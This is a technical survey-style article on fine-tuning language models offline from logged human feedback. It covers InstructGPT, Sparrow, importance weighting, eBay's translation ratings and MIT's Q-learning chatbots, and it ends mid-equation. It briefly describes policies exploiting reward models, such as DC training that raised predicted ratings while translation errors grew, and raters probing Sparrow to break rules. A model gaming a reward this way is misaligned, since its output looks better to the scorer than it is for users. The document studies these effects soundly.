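# Offline and off-policy fine-tuning of language models from logged human feedback

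## Fixed feedback data, fresh samples and distribution shift

Offline fine-tuning from logged human feedback improves a language model using a fixed record of prompts, replies and human reactions to those replies. The reactions may be star ratings, votes, clicks, choices between two answers, or what a person wrote next. In the better-known alternative, online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF), the model writes new replies throughout training and each one is scored. Offline training omits new replies, new human judgements, or both. Deployed chatbots and translation services accumulate these records as people use them, so the data cost little to collect. However, the reactions are to an earlier system's replies, and a model must reply differently from that system to improve on it.

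### Writing as a sequence of choices

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software draws one, and that token joins the text from which the next step starts. The probability of a whole reply y of T tokens to a prompt x is the product of T separate probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

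*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the usual terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn reward. The prompt plus the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the policy, π, gives each action its probability in each state. The reward is a number for how good the outcome was. For a single reply, it normally arrives once, after the last token.

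A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*). Most are gibberish, but any log contains at most a tiny fraction of the sensible ones.

Within a single reply, each new state is just the previous text plus the next token, so the transitions are deterministic. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a whole reply as one action. In a conversation, however, a person answers after the model's turn, and no amount of computation can reveal how that person would have answered a different reply. The reward may also come late. For example, a question in the second turn may seem like a delay but be the reason the fifth turn solves the problem.

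*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, defines two quantities that deal with late rewards. The state value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward if the policy chooses every action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Suppose a support chatbot can either ask for the order number (Q-value 0.8) or apologise (Q-value 0.2), and its policy asks a quarter of the time. The state value is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The Q-value of asking is 0.45 above that average, so training should make the chatbot more likely to ask.

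Q-values suit logged data because they obey a recursion over single steps:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. An algorithm can fit the equation one recorded step at a time. It can in principle join the good opening of one conversation to the good ending of another, but it may badly overestimate the Q-values of actions missing from the log.

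### How InstructGPT and Sparrow used human judgements

Fine-tuning from human feedback usually starts with an imitation policy, a model trained by supervised learning to reproduce example text. Imitation produces fluent language, but its training objective is the likelihood of each next token. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) argue in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this is only an indirect stand-in for what users want from a whole reply. The model also learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Good examples also cost more than good judgements, because a translator has to be paid to write a correct translation, whereas many more people can tell that one is bad.

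OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe, set the pattern that most later work follows or reacts against. About 40 contractors took part. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts with such answers turned GPT-3 into an imitation policy.
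2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs. A reward model learned to give the preferred output of each pair the higher score.
3. The imitation policy then wrote fresh replies to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the replies, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to score higher.

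The third step maximises more than the score. Left alone, a policy drifts towards odd replies that the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective charges for distance from the imitation policy, here π₀:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over replies that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Song and colleagues point out that measuring this penalty requires fresh samples, which matters for offline work, because the average is over the new policy's own replies.

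Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (± 3 points). They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so the gain was not limited to the people who had supplied the labels.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) applied the same idea to conversation with DeepMind's Sparrow. Raters picked the best of several possible next statements and, in a separate task, tried to get the model to break a particular rule, such as the one against financial advice. One kind of reward model learned the preferences and another learned the rule violations. Reinforcement learning then trained Sparrow one statement at a time. Each acceptable statement joined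 a store of dialogues as context for a later statement, with Sparrow playing both user and agent for up to 12 statements per dialogue. Raters tested the improved model, their judgements joined the training data, and the cycle repeated. The final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Training on the preference reward alone had led raters to prefer the model's replies more often, but it had also increased rule-breaking.

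### Fresh samples, fresh labels and a live partner

These two systems relied on resources that differ greatly in scarcity. A fresh sample is a reply that the current model writes during training, so it requires only computing. The amount of computing is not negligible, and *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes processors standing idle while the longest replies in a batch finish. A fresh label is a new human judgement on such a reply, which takes up someone's working time. The scarcest resource is a person who reads each new reply and responds to it over the course of a live conversation.

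InstructGPT's training used many fresh samples but few fresh labels. Ouyang and colleagues could in principle have kept collecting rankings of newer models' outputs, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models, with only some from the PPO models. Sparrow's training added fresh labels in repeated rounds. Raters talked to Sparrow live when probing it, but during reinforcement learning the model also wrote the user's turns, so the quality of those turns depended on how well it imitated users.

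| Way of training | Fresh samples | Fresh labels | Live partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the highly rated part of a log | no | no | no |
| InstructGPT's third step, with a finished reward model | yes | no | no |
| Sparrow over repeated rounds | yes | yes, between rounds | only during data collection |
| A chatbot that updates itself after each user's reaction | yes | yes | yes |

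The word "offline" can mean that any of the three is missing, and authors define it differently. Song and colleagues call a method online if it trains a reward model on a fixed preference dataset and then optimises on fresh samples. Their offline methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train only on the recorded pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues count among their offline methods an objective that draws new outputs from the current policy and scores them with a reward model learned from the log. InstructGPT's third step is therefore online in the first usage but can count as offline in the second. Levine and colleagues rule out further interaction with the environment. For single replies that mostly means no new human judgements, but for conversations it also means no new human turns, which is a much greater loss.

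Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the replies and off-policy when anything else did, such as an earlier version, another model or a person. Offline training on a log is almost necessarily off-policy, but online training can be off-policy too. Sparrow's online training was slightly off-policy because its sampling method cut off unlikely tokens, and Glaese and colleagues did not correct for the mismatch.

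One reason to accept a fixed record is cost. Levine and colleagues give the example of a shop's sales chatbot, for which practice on live customers may be prohibitively expensive, while recordings of human sales staff already exist or are easy to make. Another reason is safety. Some users give hostile or careless feedback, and a system that updates itself immediately may get worse in public, as in the stock example of the chatbot Tay. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore consider live updating too risky for production systems. With offline training, the developer can clean the record first, finish the model, and test it before anyone uses it. The same record can also be reused for a new algorithm or a larger model, whereas a live experiment has to start over.

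### Distribution shift and coverage

The logging policy, written μ below, is the policy that produced the replies in a log. A developer can learn a good deal from the log about replies that μ often gave, but very little about other replies. Yet the purpose of training is to find a policy that behaves differently from μ. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as a series of "what if" questions, which standard machine learning handles poorly because it assumes that the data in use will resemble the training data. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the logged replies and those that the trained model comes to produce.

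Errors compound over a long sequence. A learner that copies ideal actions may err at a rate ε on states like those in the log, but one wrong step can lead it to unfamiliar states, where that rate no longer holds and every later step may be wrong too. Over H steps, the best general guarantee on its number of mistakes therefore grows as H²ε. If the learner instead acts for itself and someone supplies the ideal action for every state it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1. These are worst-case bounds for imitation rather than for learning from reward, and the better one requires both fresh samples and fresh labels.

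Coverage expresses how well a log contains the replies that a candidate policy would give. Song and colleagues define it by the largest ratio between the two policies:

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt x and reply y

If the logging policy gave some reply with probability 0.001 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.2, C must be at least 0.2/0.001 = 200. If the logging policy could never have given that reply, no finite C is large enough, and the log contains no direct evidence of how people would react to it. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) requires a coverage assumption for preference data for the same reason, since the judged replies come from one model and the guarantee applies to another.

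Fresh samples loosen this constraint but don't remove it, because a model can only reinforce good replies that it sometimes writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on one problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination that rewarded only success. A model that had first seen the correct derivation in supervised training soon solved the problem about 85% of the time, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. Online training therefore depends on the coverage of its starting model, as offline training depends on the coverage of its log. Online training still has the advantage that each improvement changes what the model samples next.

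### Importance weighting and the length of replies

Statistics has a standard correction for data from the wrong distribution. Suppose a log holds 1,000 answers to one question, 900 of them short, with an average rating of 0.4, and 100 detailed, with an average rating of 0.8. The plain average is 0.44. A new policy would give short and detailed answers equally often. To estimate its rating, count each detailed answer 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times and each short one 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. The result is 0.6, which is exactly what the new policy would earn, and nobody had to rate anything new. In general:

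expected reward under π = average over the log of w · r, where w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The ratio w is the importance weight. On average the estimate is correct, provided that μ could have produced every reply that π might.

The importance weight of a whole reply is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences between the two policies at each token compound with length. If every token in a logged reply is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy as under the old, the reply's weight is about 2.6 at 10 tokens, 13,800 at 100 tokens (1.1¹⁰⁰) and 190 million at 200 tokens.

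Weights average 1 over everything that the logging policy writes, so replies with a weight of 13,800 can make up at most one in 13,800 of its output. A log of 1,000 replies will most likely contain none, and the estimate then misses the replies that the new policy favours. If the log does contain one, that reply dominates the estimate. Huang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted replies that would be as informative. For a log with one weight of 13,800 and 999 weights of 1, the effective sample size is 1.15.

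The example is harsh because every ratio points the same way. In an ordinary reply, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the ratios partly cancel. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the variance of the logarithm of the weight still grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective share of the logged data is about 37% at 100 tokens and one part in 22,000 at 1,000. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the variance of the weight itself as growing exponentially with length.

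In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, under fairly general conditions, roughly e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. If the new policy's replies typically look like the 100-token example, the divergence is 100 × ln 1.1 ≈ 9.5, and an accurate estimate requires on the order of 13,800 logged replies. At a divergence of 20, it would require nearly 500 million. A KL penalty therefore limits how many logged replies are needed, but only to the extent that the imitation policy it refers to resembles the policy that generated the log.

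Practitioners mostly steady the estimate by altering the weights, but then it is no longer correct on average. Some cap each weight at a maximum. Others use the ratio of each single token, which *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes as the common practical substitute, or take the geometric mean of the ratios over the reply. In the 100-token example, either of these two methods reduces the weight from 13,800 to 1.1. With the geometric mean, as Shen and colleagues note, a short and a long reply with the same ratios per token get the same weight, although their true weights may differ a thousandfold.

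Evidence on how much shift training can tolerate comes from online systems that, for speed, learn from replies a few updates old. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with replies up to ten updates old and capped the importance weights at 8. The effective sample size fell, a few replies came to dominate the updates, and accuracy dropped abruptly. Their own method stayed stable with replies as much as 128 updates old. It takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low and chooses a better baseline to subtract from the rewards. However, these replies came from a recent copy of the same model, with every probability recorded, whereas a log of customer conversations may come from a different model.

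Often the log does not allow this calculation. If people wrote the replies, the probability of each reply is unknown, and μ has to be guessed. Commercial systems usually show each user only their highest-ranked output, which the user may or may not rate. Kreutzer and colleagues call this deterministic logging. The logging policy gave the displayed output probability 1 and every alternative probability 0, so reweighting cannot reveal how good the alternatives were. Variety in the inputs might make up for the missing variety in the outputs. For example, the same word appears in translations of many different sentences, some rated well and others badly, and a model might learn from those ratings where the word belongs.

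## Translation at eBay: learning from star ratings and search clicks

eBay's Spanish site translates product titles from English by machine, and for a time it let shoppers rate the results. Anyone who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and five stars, with an invitation to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used the resulting log to train a neural translation model. Earlier work on learning translation from this kind of feedback had only simulated the users. The logging was deterministic: shoppers saw only the top-ranked translation from eBay's production system.

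The model being trained was not the system that had produced the log. It was an ordinary imitation policy, trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from public sources such as European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles, with no product titles among them. Most titles are strings of keywords ("Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger Adapter"), very different from the text it was trained on. The model could therefore improve by learning from the log which translations shoppers liked, or merely by learning what Spanish product titles look like.

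### Objectives for a log with one translation per title

Under deterministic logging, μ is 1 for every displayed translation, so the importance weight π/μ reduces to π. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, start from the objective that this leaves:

R(π) = (1/n) · Σ r_h · π(y_h | x_h)

Here n is the number of logged translations, and r_h is the reward, between 0 and 1, for translation y_h of text x_h.

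Training pushes up the probability of any logged translation with a reward above zero, even a bad one. Suppose the log holds a good translation of one title (reward 0.9) and a bad translation of another (reward 0.1), and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. R is then 0.25. If the model raises the bad translation's probability to 1, R increases to 0.275. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that R is highest when every logged translation has probability 1, so that the model simply reproduces the log. Raising a bad translation's probability also takes probability away from other translations of the same title, many of which may be better.

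Self-normalisation removes this incentive by dividing each probability by the average over the log:

π̄_h = π(y_h | x_h) / [(1/n) · Σ_j π(y_j | x_j)]

R_DPM(π) = (1/n) · Σ r_h · π̄_h

The objective is now a weighted average of the rewards, so raising a translation's probability increases the objective only if that translation's reward is above the average. The eBay paper calls this version deterministic propensity matching (DPM), where "propensity" means the probability under the logging policy. In the example, R_DPM starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.37 if the model raises the bad translation's probability to 1.

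Normalisation leaves another flaw, because R_DPM reaches its maximum of 0.9 once the bad translation's probability is zero, even if the good one's is only 0.01. Maximising R_DPM would also require giving zero probability to a translation with a reward of 0.89 if another one in the log had 0.9. The objective does not control where the freed probability goes, and it may go to unlogged translations worse than the one they replace.

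The doubly controlled objective (DC) adds a reward model, r̂, trained on the log:

R_DC(π) = (1/n) · Σ_h [ (r_h − r̂(x_h, y_h)) · π̄_h + Σ_y r̂(x_h, y) · π(y | x_h) ]

The last sum runs over possible translations y of the text, including ones that nobody has rated, and moves probability towards those that the reward model scores highly. The first part corrects the reward model where there is a real reward. If the reward model predicts 0.6 for a logged translation and the user gave it 0.4, the difference of −0.2 pushes that translation's probability down.

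Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these objectives on older, statistical translation systems with simulated feedback. They measured the results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. On German talks, DPM gained 0.67 points and a tuned version of DC gained 2.02, compared with 2.82 from training on the human references. Logs with randomly sampled translations gave almost the same results as deterministic ones, which supports the idea that variety in the inputs can make up for missing variety in the outputs. However, the system for these talks had only 12 adjustable weights, so feedback on one sentence affected the translation of every other. A neural network has millions of weights and can change how it translates one title without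 improving on the rest.

Kreutzer and colleagues had to adapt the objectives to such a network. Normalising over the whole log took too much computation, so they normalised over batches of 30 titles. They also subtracted the running average of past rewards, so that a below-average rating lowered a translation's probability.

### What the star ratings measured

The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. When several shoppers rated the same title, the researchers averaged their ratings. The ratings were mostly high, and 40,064 titles had a full five stars.

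To check the shoppers' star ratings, three bilingual annotators re-rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. Their average ratings were almost unrelated to the shoppers' (a rank correlation of −0.05). The shoppers weren't necessarily wrong, because the annotators barely agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Translated strings of keywords are hard to rate even with written instructions, which the shoppers didn't have.

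Another three annotators had the easier task of judging whether a shopper's rating was right. By majority vote they accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, and they agreed with one another much better (0.45). They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. For instance, shoppers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the annotators had rated 4.66 on average. A low rating may have been a complaint about the product, the picture or the purchase. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, adds that the ratings were available only in aggregate, so no one could adjust for harsh raters or drop careless ones.

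### Real ratings, shuffled ratings and no ratings

The researchers compared training on the ratings with supervised learning, which treats the logged translations as correct. Supervised learning can use the whole log or only the translations rated five stars (filtered fine-tuning). The researchers also tried a mixed objective that combines supervised learning with training on the model's own translations. The model samples five translations of each title, a program scores each one by its BLEU against the logged translation, and training favours the higher-scoring ones.

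| Training on the star-rating log | Ratings used | Fresh translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 28.38 |
| DPM | real | no | 28.19 |
| DPM | shuffled | no | 28.19 |
| DC | real | yes | 28.41 |
| Supervised, all logged translations | none | no | 31.98 |
| Mixed, all logged translations | none | yes | 34.47 |
| Mixed, random subset | none | yes | 34.16 |
| Mixed, five-star translations only | as a filter | yes | 34.35 |

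For the shuffled run, the researchers randomly reassigned the ratings among the translations and trained again. The result was exactly as good as with the real ratings, so DPM had learned nothing useful from shoppers' ratings of particular translations.

This control is informative only if it can also detect a real signal. In a simulation on 62,162 titles, with rewards computed from human reference translations, DPM scored 30.19, compared with 28.20 when the rewards were shuffled. DC scored 31.11, close to the 31.78 of an online method that received a reward for each fresh translation. DPM can therefore learn from a deterministic log when the rewards are consistent, and Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the star ratings were too unreliable. They are probably right, but the simulation also used a log of the starting model's own translations, while the real log came from the production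 system, so real training also involved a larger distribution shift.

The supervised runs improved substantially without using any ratings. Training on every logged translation added 3.6 points, and the mixed objective added 6.1. The difference between training on only the five-star translations and training on a random subset of the same size was 0.19, which was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the shuffled test, because 55% of the random subset also had five stars. Both tests suggest that the model benefited from seeing Spanish product titles, regardless of how shoppers had rated them.

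The model trained on logged translations was in effect copying the production system, which already translated titles well. Supervised training on human translations of a similar number of titles scored 31.72, slightly below the 31.98 from training on the logged machine translations. Training on a log may therefore improve a model even if the feedback is worthless, as long as a better system wrote the replies. For this reason, Kreutzer recommends plain supervised training on the log as the baseline for any later method meant to learn from feedback.

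A later experiment suggests that new English titles alone would not have been enough. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had argued that gains from reinforcement learning in translation probably came from side effects, such as making the model's most likely words even more likely, rather than from the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by adapting a German–English model to a new kind of text. Training on the model's own translations, or with the same reward for every translation, gained at most about 0.1 BLEU, while informative rewards gained up to 6.7. Training a model only on its own translations of unfamiliar text gives it no information about which are better, so what helped at eBay was most likely the other system's output.

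The DC result shows how a reward model can mislead training. Training raised the average predicted rating by 1.49 from a starting score of 53.93, but BLEU hardly changed. The translation error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, rose from 57.58 to 64.25. The correlation between predicted and real star ratings was only 0.12, compared with 0.88 in the simulation, and the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. DC trains on fresh samples, which gave the translation model many chances to produce these overrated translations.

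Of the methods in the table, only DPM and supervised training are strictly offline. DC and the mixed objective use fresh samples but need no fresh labels, because a reward model or a BLEU program scores the samples. Fresh samples accounted for about 2.5 points of the mixed objective's 6.1-point gain. Some of that may come from rewarding BLEU and then testing on BLEU, but the translation error rate also improved, from 51.08 with supervised training to 47.97.

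### Search clicks as feedback

Shoppers also gave feedback without being asked, by clicking on search results. When someone typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it into English, searched the English titles and displayed the matches in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a match, eBay stored the сriginal query, its translation and the title in both languages. Kreutzer and colleagues discarded records if the query was the same in both languages or if over 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. They kept 164,065 records, 15% of the total.

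The click is used only to select the record, and the reward is query recall, the fraction of the query's words that appear in the translated title. This assumes that shoppers like titles that contain the words they searched for. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained "bicicleta" but translated "lock" as "cerradura", the word for a door lock. The title contains one of the two query words, so its query recall is 0.5.

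This reward is much more practical than a star rating because a program can check any new translation of the title against the same query, while a rating applies only to the translation that was shown. The model sampled five translations of each title, and the program rewarded each word that matched the query, allowing for small differences in spelling. The researchers combined this with supervised training on the logged translations, because otherwise the model would have learned to output only the query. Like the mixed objective, the method needs fresh samples but no new human judgements.

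It reached 34.52 BLEU, the best result among the methods trained on user logs. Query recall on 2,000 test titles rose from 45.96% to 68.12%, a gain of 22 points. The paper's text gives the gain as 12 points, but the recall figures here come from its table.

Most of that gain did not depend on the queries. The mixed objective, trained on the same log without the word-matching reward, reached a recall of 63.21% and a BLEU of 34.39, so the reward added about 5 points of recall and only 0.13 of BLEU. Those 5 points matter because they took the model past the production system's own recall of 65.33%, which copying alone had not achieved. But recall is also what the training rewarded, and the published examples include both an improvement and an error. In the title for a set of make-up brushes, the model learned to write "brochas", the shopper's word, instead of the production system's "pinceles".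 In the same title, it translated "foundation", the cosmetic, as "fundación", a charitable institution.

### Getting more reliable judgements

If unreliable ratings were the problem at eBay, more reliable ones should help. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had students fluent in German and English judge 800 translations of talks. Sixteen of them gave ratings from 1 to 5, and another 14 chose the better of two translations. Agreement was about the same in both groups (0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect), although comparisons are often thought to be easier. Adjusting for each person's habit of rating high or low raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. Keeping only the eight people who were most consistent when they saw the same translation twice raised it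 to 0.51. For comparisons, a similar filter reached 0.39 with five people left. Neither correction was possible at eBay because its ratings were aggregated.

Training directly on the 800 rated translations improved a translation model from 27.0 to 27.5 BLEU. Training it on new translations scored by a reward model raised it to 28.1 when the reward model had learned from the ratings, and to 27.8 when it had learned from comparisons. The larger gain, 1.1 points, was a fifth of the 5.5 points gained with unlimited exact rewards. The students' ratings did not produce all of that 1.1-point gain, because the reward model also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatically computed scores. A run with the students' ratings shuffled would have shown how much they contributed.

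Another remedy is to ask people for feedback that is easier to give. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) worked on a system that turns questions about maps, such as how many hotels there are in Paris, into database queries. Few users can read such a query, and checking its answer by hand would be tedious. The researchers therefore converted each query into short statements about details such as the town and the kind of place. Nine people then marked the statements right or wrong, taking 16.4 seconds per query on average. The marks showed which parts of a query were wrong, so the system could learn from the correct parts of a failed query.

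Training used 995 logged queries and no fresh samples. Lawrence and Riezler also found a way to normalise over the whole log that takes less computation, by computing the average probability from a slightly older copy of the model and updating it only occasionally. The system's F1 score, which combines how often it answers with how often the answers are right, rose from 57.45 to 58.44. This gain was small, but larger than the gain from supervised training on the 531 queries that people had marked as entirely correct, which reached 57.79 and was not a significant improvement.

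## The MIT chatbots: Q-learning from recorded conversations

eBay's translation of one product title had no effect on the next title, but in a conversation each reply influences what the person writes next. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to learn from records of this kind, using casual chats between people and small neural chatbots. Their first study was *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, then repeated the work with a larger log, a different starting model, new rewards and new raters. Training in both studies used only the log, with no fresh samples and no fresh labels.

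### Recording conversations and computing rewards

The conversations came from a website where people could chat with neural models in real time. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues built the site, described in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), because they distrusted ratings of isolated replies. One of their chatbots answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks sensible on its own, but in a longer chat the bot apologised repeatedly. Users could vote each reply up or down. After the chat, they rated the bot's quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, each from 1 to 7.

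The researchers put over 40 models with different architectures and training data online, so the logging policy was a mixture. The 2019 log held 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and the bot's reply. The 2020 log held 46,061, of which 45,179 remained after the researchers removed profanities, invalid inputs and one-character messages.

Few users voted often, so most of the rewards came from what people wrote. A program computed them after the conversations had ended:

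- For sentiment, a network trained on Twitter posts predicted which of 64 emojis would suit the user's message. Each emoji had a weight, positive or negative, and the weighted sum was the reward.
- For laughter, the program counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's message.
- For length, it counted the words in the user's message or the turns in the conversation. In a conversation of N turns, reply n earned γ^(N−n) · N. With γ at 0.5, the last reply of a ten-turn chat earned 10 and the one before it earned 5.
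- For questions, the bot earned half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.
- For votes, the program added up the user's clicks.

The researchers computed rewards afterwards, so they could try a new reward on old conversations, which is also an advantage of eBay's query matching. In 2020 they calculated about 30 candidates and checked which ones were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. They dropped conversation length because it was not higher for upvoted replies. They kept eight rewards, including the user's sentiment, the user's laughter and two measures of how closely the reply matched the user's message. The other four (questions, sentiment and two penalties for repetition) depended only on the bot's own words, so a bot could score well on them without pleasing the user.

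### Why the maximum overestimates

The recursion for Q-values in the first section used the state value, which averages over the tokens that the policy might choose. Q-learning uses the best token instead:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman update. If the recorded token a ends the chatbot's reply, the next state s′ includes the person's answer. Taking the maximum means assuming that the chatbot will make the best choice at every later step, so in principle training can find a better policy than any of the 40 that produced the log.

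However, the values inside the maximum are only estimates. Suppose every possible next token is worth 0.5, and the network's estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9. Even if the estimates average 0.5, the update uses the largest, 0.9. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that estimation errors from any source can push the maximum up in this way, and that the bias typically grows with the number of actions.

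The MIT chatbots chose among 20,000 tokens. If all the tokens were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest value estimate would be about four standard deviations too high. With eight actions, as in a typical video game, it would be 1.4 standard deviations too high. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that current vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 would raise the overestimate only to about 4.2 standard deviations. These figures are only illustrative, because real tokens are not equally good and a network's errors are not independent.

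The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the previous token, and so on back through the conversation. If every maximum adds four standard deviations, the inflation settles at 4γ/(1 − γ) standard deviations, which is 4 when γ is 0.5, the setting Jaques and colleagues used, and 396 when γ is 0.99. A low γ therefore limits the inflation, but it also gives later rewards little weight. At 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one.

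Overestimated Q-values change the policy only when the errors are uneven, because raising every value by the same amount leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. The errors are likely to be largest for tokens that a fixed log doesn't contain in a given context. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values a network assigns to actions outside the data. An online system can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a lower reward than it predicted, and lowering its estimate. A chatbot trained on a log can't try a strange phrase and observe the user's puzzled reply, so the phrase keeps its high value.

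Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hopping robot. Two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data as it arrived, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other performed much worse in every trial. Even an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour failed to learn. It soon began selecting actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

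### Keeping the chatbot close to plausible language

The MIT group started from a pretrained model, the imitation policy here, which was a recurrent network that had learned to continue casual conversations from Reddit. Its weights initialized both the Q-network and the target network, a slowly updated copy that supplies the values on the right-hand side of the update. Plausible words therefore started with higher values than implausible ones. This saved a lot of computing, since pretraining took about six hours and reinforcement learning only about 30 minutes. However, in 2020 the models trained with no constraint beyond this initialization quickly moved away from the pretrained model and kept moving further.

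The next remedy was to use pessimistic estimates of future reward. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, so repeated passes over the same text give slightly different Q-values. The researchers ran the target network several times (five in 2020), took the lowest value for each token, and then took the maximum over tokens. If the five passes made independent errors, the bias in the 20,000-token example would fall from about 4 standard deviations to about 1.2. But the passes share most of their weights and all of their training data, so they may agree on the same overestimate. Taking the minimum penalises tokens on which the passes disagree, but it does not remove an overestimate they share.

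The MIT group compared their method with batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues had designed to reduce extrapolation error. It learns which actions are likely in the data, samples a few of them, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for deterministic problems with a finite number of states, a simple form of the method performs at least as well as the policy that produced the data. This guarantee doesn't extend to conversation, because people's answers are not deterministic. The original method was built for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, so the MIT group made a discrete version (DBCQ). It sampled candidate tokens from the pretrained language model, also used the dropout minimum, and left out a component that slightly adjusts each sampled action.

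The MIT group's own method built the pretrained model into the reward. If p is the pretrained model's probability for a token and π is the new policy's, each token earns

r(s, a)/c + ln p(a | s) − ln π(a | s)

where c sets the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. Averaged over the new policy's own replies, the last two terms are the KL penalty from the first section with the sign reversed. Suppose the new policy gives a token a probability of 0.2. If the pretrained model gave it 0.1, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If the pretrained model gave it 0.0001, the penalty is 7.6. The term −ln π also discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few stock phrases, a common failing of chatbots.

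InstructGPT's training computed its KL penalty on replies newly generated by the model. Q-learning can instead apply the penalty to each recorded token, so it needs no new replies. But training then corrects only the values of tokens that appear in the log. For all other tokens, the chatbot depends on what it inherited from the pretrained model and on how the network generalises.

The last change replaced the maximum itself. In the soft update, the value of a token, now written Ψ, is

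Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + ln p(a | s) + γ · ln Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

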